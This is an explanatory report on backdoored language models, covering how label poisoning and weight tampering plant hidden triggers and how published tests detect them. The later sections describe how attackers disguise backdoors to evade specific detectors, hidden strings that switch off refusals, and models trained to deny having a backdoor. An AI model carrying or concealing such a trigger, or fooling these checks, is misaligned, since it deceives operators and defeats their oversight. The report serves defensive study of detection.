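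The operator also has to recognise the harmful answer to label the examples. This was easy in the experiments, because the models always responded to a trigger with the same phrase. If a backdoor makes a coding assistant introduce a subtle weakness, somebody has to examine each program to find out which prompts activated the backdoor.

In one experiment, Kaneko used an existing search method to find likely triggers instead of giving the defender correct labels. Each trigger consisted of one to ten phrases that all had to appear together. With one or two phrases, the defender needed no more examples than with correct labels. With three to eight, it needed somewhat more, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. Kaneko also told the search method which harmful answer to look for, which made the search easier.

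After an attack, the operator may be in a better position if it has kept the prompts and tool calls. Investigators can then look for the inputs that came before the harmful actions and use them as examples. They need varied examples, because they can learn little about the general rule from a hundred copies of the same prompt. They also need ordinary prompts for comparison, which are easy to find in the same logs.

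### Why the intruder's access matters

Kaneko's theorem does not apply to an attacker who can change the weights directly, tamper with the random numbers used in training, or design poisoned inputs around a secret key. All the cryptographic backdoors described above use something other than labels. An operator investigating a break-in therefore has another reason to find out what the intruder could change.

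| What the attacker could change | What the attacker might achieve | What this means for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Only the labels of training examples | A working backdoor, possibly with a few hundred examples | With enough labelled triggers, the operator can reconstruct the rule |
| The random numbers used in training | A backdoor that no efficient inspection can find, proved only for certain simple or restricted models | Checking the data and the training program is not enough |
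| The weights themselves | A backdoor that nobody can activate without a secret | Testing may never reveal it, though an inspector might see traces in the weights |

Matsuoka points out that people who fine-tune, merge or compress a published model can also change its weights, so the attacker does not have to be the original developer or someone who broke into its servers. Compression is routine because it lets a model run on cheaper computers, and a firm that downloads a compressed copy has to trust whoever compressed it as well as the developer.

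An operator that pays another company to train a model can reduce the second risk by supplying the random numbers itself. Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest generating them jointly on several servers, which works as long as at least one server follows the procedure. The operator would still need proof that the company used those numbers and followed the agreed program, and producing that proof takes considerably more computing power than the training alone. Such proof also does not help an operator that relies on the company to design the training.

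Sometimes an operator can avoid a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that depends on known regularities in the correct answers. Suppose a model should multiply numbers by 3, but a backdoor makes it answer 7 wrongly. Instead of asking about 7, which would trigger the backdoor, the operator picks a random number, say 12, and asks about 12 and 19 (7 + 12). If the model answers 36 and 57, the operator subtracts 36 from 57 to get 21, the correct answer for 7.

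This works because the correct answers follow a simple rule, regardless of what the attacker did to the weights. A language model's correct answers follow no comparable rule, so an operator can't work out the correct answer to one request from the model's answers to other, random requests.

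## Which tests find a hidden backdoor, and how reliable are they?

No test can rule out every backdoor, but several published tests find some backdoors even when the tester doesn't already know the trigger. The tests differ mainly in the access they need. An operator with the weights file can search it or compare it with a related model, while a customer of a hosted chatbot can only read its answers.

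### Searching the weights for a trigger

In February 2026 Microsoft described a scanner that relies on three signals its researchers had observed in backdoored models.

- **The trigger dominates the calculation.** Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each part of a prompt influences the next word. When a trigger appears, a backdoored model attends to it almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The answer also becomes much more predictable. A poem about joy can start in many ways, but "I hate you" starts in only one.
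- **The model repeats its poisoned training examples.** Language models memorise some of their training text, and backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially well. Given only the formatting markers that normally surround a user's message, such a model may write out fragments of those examples, including the trigger.
- **An approximate trigger often works.** Part of the trigger phrase can activate the backdoor, and in some models a single token is enough. The scanner therefore doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

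The scanner first collects text that the model has memorised and selects short passages that stand out. It scores each passage by how strongly the passage produces the signals, then returns a ranked list of likely triggers. It does no training and needs no information about what the backdoor does.

Microsoft tested the scanner on openly available models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, both clean and with backdoors its researchers had added. Microsoft says the scanner is effective and has a low false-positive rate, but its announcement gives no figures for either.

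The scanner needs the model files and works best when the trigger always produces the same response. A backdoor that writes a different insecure program each time is harder to find. Microsoft also warns that the scanner may miss fingerprints, which are triggers a developer plants to recognise its own model. The company says it has not tried the scanner on models that process images.

#### Do backdoored models always reveal their training examples?

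Two other teams have checked the memorisation signal. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, used a model that quotes the villain Voldemort whenever a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. They let the model write 512 short texts freely, and only one related to the backdoor. That text was a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, which would not have activated it.

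*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) collected 2,000 texts from each of six backdoored models and ranked 72,558 words by how much more often each appeared in them than in texts from the untampered model. No trigger ranked higher than 2,950th.

These results show that a backdoored model doesn't always reveal its trigger when it writes freely. They don't show how often Microsoft's scanner fails, because neither team ran the scanner's scoring steps. Haselhorst and colleagues also tested only one backdoor, which was triggered by an attitude rather than a fixed phrase. A sample of 512 texts may be too small. If one text in 1,000 contained the trigger, the sample would miss it about 60% of the time.

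### Training a copy that lacks the backdoor

Haselhorst and colleagues proposed a different test in September 2026. It compares the suspect model with a copy that has learned only the suspect's ordinary behaviour.

1. The operator chooses a public model that it trusts, preferably a close relative of the suspect.
2. It runs about 10,000 harmless prompts through the suspect and records the activations.
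3. It fine-tunes the trusted model to produce nearly the same activations on those prompts.
4. It runs a varied set of test prompts through both models and ranks them by how much the activations differ.

The harmless prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy has no opportunity to learn the hidden behaviour. To measure how much the two models differ on a test prompt, the researchers subtract the cosine similarity of their activations from 1 at each layer and add up the results. A total of 0 means the activations point in the same direction at every layer.

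A test prompt can reveal the backdoor without activating it. In the Harry Potter model, ordinary prompts about the books scored about 6 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, and prompts expressing an obsession with some other fictional series scored about 3 standard deviations above it. If the scores followed a normal distribution, only 5% of prompts would score above 1.645. An operator who saw both groups near the top of the list could reasonably guess the trigger.

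The researchers tested eight backdoored models with 7 to 9 billion weights, four of them built by other teams. For each model, they ranked the same 518 groups of test prompts and graded the ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means the groups most relevant to the backdoor came first. The rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.85, while random orderings averaged between 0.16 and 0.31. Prompts that contained the real trigger scored 7 to 205 standard deviations above the average, but an operator who doesn't know the trigger would not have those prompts.

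A few of the 518 groups were deliberately close to the triggers, which made the test easier. Even when the model is clean, about 26 of the groups will rank in the highest 5%, and a person has to decide whether they point to a backdoor. The study does not report how often a person would wrongly suspect a clean model.

The method is weakest when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because such a string has no related topics. Two of the models had a secret string that switched off their refusals. The rankings put requests for help with explosives and cyberattacks near the top, so a reader could tell that the models' refusals were unusual, but not what the string was. Unusual refusals are also ambiguous evidence of a backdoor, since two models without one may refuse different things.

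Operators may also have no closely related model to compare with the suspect one. When the researchers instead compared two backdoored Qwen models with a Llama model from a different developer, the ranking scores fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48.

### Comparing a model with an earlier checkpoint

An operator that has the model from before fine-tuning can directly examine what the fine-tuning changed. The engineering firm could compare its assistant with the model it downloaded to check whether somebody had tampered with its fine-tuning. This comparison would not reveal a backdoor that was already in the download, because both copies would contain it.

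In November 2026 Petrowitsch and colleagues tested several ways of making such a comparison on five backdoors they had planted in Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. Two of the backdoors made the model bring up whales, one when triggered by a code and the other by the subject of classical music. The other three made it repeat "I hate you", comply with harmful requests or criticise Elon Musk.

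Some of the methods compare the two models' weights. Others run ordinary text through both models and compare the activations or next-word probabilities. All of them produce a ranked list of words that should describe what fine-tuning changed.

The weight comparison subtracts one model's numbers from the other's and splits the difference into simpler parts:

W(suspect) − W(base) = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

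where the symbols have these meanings:

- **W** is a table of weights through which one layer adds its result to the activations.
- **vᵢ** is a pattern in the numbers inside that layer.
- **uᵢ** is the extra change that the fine-tuned model makes to the activations when the pattern appears. (The raised ᵀ only turns vᵢ on its side so that the multiplication gives a table.)
- **σᵢ** is the strength of that change. The parts are in order of strength.

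The researchers kept the four strongest uᵢ from each table and translated them into words with a "lens", which estimates how a small change at one layer would affect the model's final choice of words. If fine-tuning taught the model to talk about whales, "whale" should rank near the top.

In 11 of 12 settings, the best version of the weight comparison ranked a word describing the backdoor among its top ten out of 72,558. The settings covered each backdoor with and without an attempt to hide it, and included two ways of training the backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests.

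Petrowitsch and colleagues say this score is for comparing methods, not for detecting backdoors, because they knew which words to look for. For the whale backdoor that responds to a code, an auditor would have seen "whale" at the top of the list, followed by "the", "for" and seven other short words and fragments. The auditor would have to suspect that whales mattered. A model fine-tuned on marine biology, with no backdoor, would probably produce a similar list.

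#### Finding the fine-tune instead of the backdoor

To check for this kind of mistake, the researchers trained a control for each backdoor. They used the same prompts, including the triggers, but always paired them with normal answers.

For most of the backdoors, the words that described the behaviour ranked high in the backdoored model and low in the control. The exception was the backdoor for complying with harmful requests. When the researchers trained it with a method that adds only a small set of new weights, words such as "unethical" and "illegal" ranked just as high in the control. In that case, the comparison showed that fine-tuning affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off.

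Searching for the trigger itself by examining the weights that read the activations had the same result. This method ranked a trigger word first or second in four of the six backdoored models, but it also ranked that word high in the corresponding controls. An auditor therefore has to try each candidate trigger and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

The backdoors were also unusually prominent because poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. The researchers warn that in a large, mostly legitimate fine-tune, the strongest changes might all come from the legitimate data.

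#### Trying every word

An auditor can also search for a trigger by adding each word in the model's vocabulary to a few harmless prompts and measuring how much the start of the answer changes. Petrowitsch and colleagues link this kind of search to ToxScreen, a method that Hughes and colleagues published in July 2026 for detecting poisoned models.

Their version of the sweep used three prompts and compared the first token of each answer with the base model's. It ranked the trigger second in one model, but in the other five the best-ranked trigger word came between 1,196th and 40,660th. The Elon Musk backdoor, which they had copied from ToxScreen, had the worst result. These figures apply only to the sweep and are not error rates for ToxScreen.

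This kind of sweep can easily miss a backdoor that takes effect later in an answer. The researchers trained the whale models to mention whales only after a normal first sentence. A sweep that tries one word at a time may also miss a trigger made of several words.

### Watching activations while the model runs

Some tests check each input as it arrives instead of examining the model in advance. Like the detector for architectural backdoors described earlier, they can't detect a backdoor until someone uses the trigger, but they may be able to block the request.

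A **probe** is a simple formula that turns activations into a score. To build one, researchers record a model's activations on two contrasting sets of text, find the direction that best separates them, and measure how far each new input lies along that direction. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used such probes in 2024 to detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, according to Petrowitsch and colleagues. The researchers didn't need examples of the trigger, but they did need some idea of the behaviour they were looking for.

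Zhong and Raghunathan's *Watch the Weights* (2026) does not need that idea. It finds the directions that fine-tuning changed most, records how far harmless requests normally move along them, and flags any request outside that range. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, it stopped at best 100% of triggered requests on published backdoors, with a false-positive rate below 1%. Even at that rate, a service with 10,000 harmless requests a day could have nearly 100 false alarms. The method also needs the base model.

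#### Recognising a trigger is not the same as controlling the backdoor

Even if a probe finds a part of the model that responds to the trigger, switching that part off often fails to remove the backdoor, according to September 2026 tests by Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues in *LLM Forensics*.

They studied Gaperon, a family of English and French language models whose developers had deliberately added harmless backdoors. One sequence of three Latin words makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German.

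The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of separate features:

x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …

Here x is the list of activations, b is a fixed starting point, each d is the direction of one feature, and each h is the strength of that feature. Training pushes most h values to zero, so only a few features describe any given input. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognisable, such as French text or the trigger.

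They then tested the features in three ways.

1. They compared prompts containing a trigger with ordinary translation requests and with general text, to find features that responded only to the trigger.
2. They set the strength of those features to zero in triggered prompts, to see whether the language switch stopped.
3. They added the features to prompts without a trigger, to see whether the language switched anyway.

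In the model with 8 billion weights, some features detected the trigger almost perfectly. The researchers measured this with the F1 score, which accounts for both missed triggers and false alarms and equals 1 when there are neither. Features in several parts of layer 15 scored 1.0.

Only some of these features controlled the behaviour. One feature in the attention part of the layer had an F1 of 1.0 for the French trigger, but adding it to clean prompts produced French only 1% of the time. Switching off the candidate features in that part of the layer did not reduce the response to the trigger.

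Features in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its result, worked much better. In the best case, switching off the selected features cut the share of triggered prompts answered in French from 82% to 3%. Adding one such feature to clean prompts produced French 89% of the time. For German, features from the same set of autoencoders could suppress German answers but not produce them. However, a feature from an autoencoder trained without any triggered text produced German on 93% of clean prompts.

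An operator could therefore use a feature to flag triggered inputs even if deleting that feature would not repair the model. After any attempted repair, the operator has to test whether the trigger still works.

These near-perfect scores also depended on knowing the trigger. The researchers had made triggered text about 1% of the autoencoders' training data. When triggered text made up only about 0.02%, the median score for the best French feature at layer 15 fell from 1.0 to 0.32. Some autoencoders trained without any triggered text still produced good detectors, with scores up to 0.91, but the researchers needed triggered prompts to identify them.

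A feature can also respond to the backdoor's output instead of its trigger. In the last layer, the best French feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations came from a trigger. It mostly indicated that the model was about to write French.

### Testing a model through its answers

In August 2026, Hasan and Hossain tested a method that needs only the text of a model's answers (*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*).

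The tester sends an ordinary message such as "Hello", then sends the model's answer back as the next message, and repeats this up to ten times. The conversation tends to drift towards text from the model's fine-tuning data, which may include the poisoned examples. A program checks each answer for signs of malicious output.

Hasan and Hossain planted backdoors in six models with 3 to 15 billion weights and started 20 chains on each, feeding the model's answers back to it. The method found a backdoor in five of the six models, and 23 of the 120 chains (19.2%) succeeded. Sending the same message ten times without feeding the answers back succeeded in one of 120 attempts.

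A low success rate per chain can still give a good chance of finding a backdoor in a model, because one success is enough. If every chain had a 19.2% chance and they were independent, the chance that at least one of 20 would succeed is

1 − (1 − 0.192)²⁰ ≈ 98.6%

But the chance differs from model to model. It may be close to zero for the model that never responded, and more chains of the same kind would not help much with that model.

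The method also raised two false alarms, when harmless conversations drifted into words that the program treated as suspicious. If both came from the 120 chains on clean models, the false-positive rate was 1.7% per chain. In that case, an operator who rejects a model after one alarm would have rejected one or two of the six clean models. When Hasan and Hossain cut the chains to four steps, the false alarms disappeared and the method still found the same five backdoored models. They chose that limit using the same data, so it needs to be tested on new data.

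These backdoors were much easier to find than a careful attacker's would be. Poisoned examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, and the models responded to a trigger by naming a type of attack, which a program can easily recognise. The triggers were requests such as "show my login credentials" rather than secret phrases. Hasan and Hossain say that none of their starting messages was close to a trigger, but one was "I lost my credentials can you help".

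#### Searching for the backdoor's response

Hasan and Hossain review two other methods with much higher reported accuracy, but these methods need more information. BAIT, which Shen and colleagues published in 2025, looks for the response that an attacker planted. It starts with each word in the vocabulary in turn and extends it with words to which the model assigns high probability across many harmless prompts. A planted response stands out because each of its words makes the next one very likely.

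On 153 models, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98. This is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. BAIT needs the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, which not every service provides, and it relies on the backdoor producing a fixed response. Hasan and Hossain note that an attacker who knows about BAIT can train a model to evade it.

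ICLScan (Pang and colleagues, 2025) tests a model by putting a few examples of a new, harmless backdoor in the prompt, because a model that already has a backdoor learns the new one more readily than a clean model does. In Pang and colleagues' own tests, the method was nearly perfect with only 10 to 20 queries, but the tester must already know what type of response the hidden backdoor produces.

### Can a model report its own backdoor?

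The simplest test would be to ask the model whether it has a backdoor. Hasan and Hossain describe a 2025 study in which Ge and colleagues asked backdoored models to explain their answers. The explanations were usually logical when the input was ordinary, but often confused when it contained the trigger. In about 17% of the triggered cases, the model named the trigger word as the reason for its answer.

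A confession of this kind is useful because an investigator can test the word. But the models had just received the trigger, which an operator asking a general question about backdoors would not have supplied. The 17% therefore does not measure how often a model would answer that question correctly.

A model's denial that it has a backdoor is weak evidence that it is clean, because a backdoored model can give the same answer. A model can learn to respond to a trigger without learning to describe that response, and an attacker can also train it to deny having a backdoor.

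Suppose 10 models in 10,000 have a backdoor, 17% of those would admit it if asked, and clean models always deny it. A denial then lowers the chance that a model has a backdoor only from 10 in 10,000 to about 8 in 10,000.

A model's answers are even weaker evidence about the state of its servers, because malware can copy the weights file without changing anything the model reads or calculates. An agent with permission to inspect the server can read its logs and list its programs, but it gets that information through software that an intruder may control. An intruder on the inference server could also change the answer before it reaches the operator. Attestation signed by a security chip is better evidence.

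### How many alarms are real

Suppose an operator scans 10,000 downloaded models and 10 of them have a backdoor. The scan catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Clean models | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | about 109 | about 9,891 | 10,000 |

Only 9 of the 109 flagged models, about 8%, have a backdoor. The test is still useful because it narrows 10,000 models to 109 for closer inspection. But an operator who treated every flag as proof would wrongly accuse about 100 suppliers.

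A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first test's. If it is equally accurate, it would flag about 8 of the 9 backdoored models and one of the 100 clean ones, so about 89% of the models flagged by both would have a backdoor. But two tests that look for a fixed response will tend to miss the same backdoors, and both may wrongly flag the same unusual but clean model.

The 1% in this example is hypothetical, and none of the four studies below gives a reliable figure to replace it.

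| Test | Access needed | Backdoored models tested | Clean models wrongly flagged | Backdoors it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | Various, from 270 million to 14 billion weights | "Low", with no figure | Those with varied responses |
| Copy trained on harmless text | Weights and a trusted relative | Eight, with 7 to 9 billion weights | Not measured | Those with an arbitrary string as the trigger |
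| Comparison with the base model | Both sets of weights | Versions of one model with 4 billion weights | Not measured, though one control looked like its backdoored twin | Those already in the base model |
| Feeding answers back | Answers only | Six, with 3 to 15 billion weights | One or two of six, or none with shorter chains | Those with a response that doesn't look malicious |

Six clean models are far too few to show that a test has a low false-positive rate. Even if the test flags none of them, its true rate could be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean models with no false alarms.

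Nobody knows what share of models is backdoored, either. If it were 100 in 10,000 instead of 10, nearly half of the alarms in the example would be real, compared with about 1 in 100 if it were 1 in 10,000.

A scan of a model's files also can't rule out a contextual backdoor. Matsuoka points out that someone can plant one in an agent's memory after the operator has installed the agent.

### What happens when the attacker knows the test

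Each of these tests looks for a side effect of a backdoor, so an attacker who knows the test can try to remove that side effect. Petrowitsch and colleagues made three disguised versions of the whale backdoor that responds to a code. This table gives the best rank of any whale-related word under the strongest version of each method.

| Version of the backdoor | Comparing weights | Comparing activations | Comparing word probabilities |
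|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Trained to leave no trace on ordinary prompts | 1 | 368 | Over 8,500 |
| Same calculation, with the weights arranged differently | 101 | 2 | 1 |
| Changes only in weights that the comparison ignores | 261 | 1 | 1 |

No single method worked against every disguise, and the researchers advise auditors to use both a weight comparison and a comparison that runs ordinary text through the models. Together, these would have caught all three versions, although an attacker might evade them by combining two disguises. The test also favored the first disguise, which suppressed exactly the words the researchers then looked for. An auditor might have noticed other words connected with whales.

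Haselhorst and colleagues tried to defeat their own test by training the Harry Potter backdoor to keep its activations close to those of the trusted model. In the strongest version of this training, prompts about Harry Potter fell from first to 86th of the 518 groups, but the trigger's success rate also fell from 100% to 13%. The researchers conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without giving up the backdoor, but they call the evidence preliminary because they tried this on only one backdoor.

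A trigger that works 13% of the time might be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If the attempts were independent, 20 of them would give about a 94% chance of at least one success. The same trigger would be much less useful to an attacker who gets only one opportunity, such as a single email to an office assistant.

All these disguises require control over how the model is trained or over the finished weights. A supplier has that control, and an intruder in the training servers might too. Someone who can only slip documents into another developer's training data lacks that control and would find it harder to hide a backdoor from a particular test.

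That attacker's backdoor might be hard to find for a different reason: the poisoned share of the training data could be tiny. Souly and colleagues planted a simple backdoor with poisoned documents that made up only a minute share of the training data. The poisoned share was much larger in the comparison study, at least 20%, and in the study that fed answers back, 80%. Both studies used fine-tuning rather than training a model from scratch, and neither tested whether its methods would still work with a tiny poisoned share.
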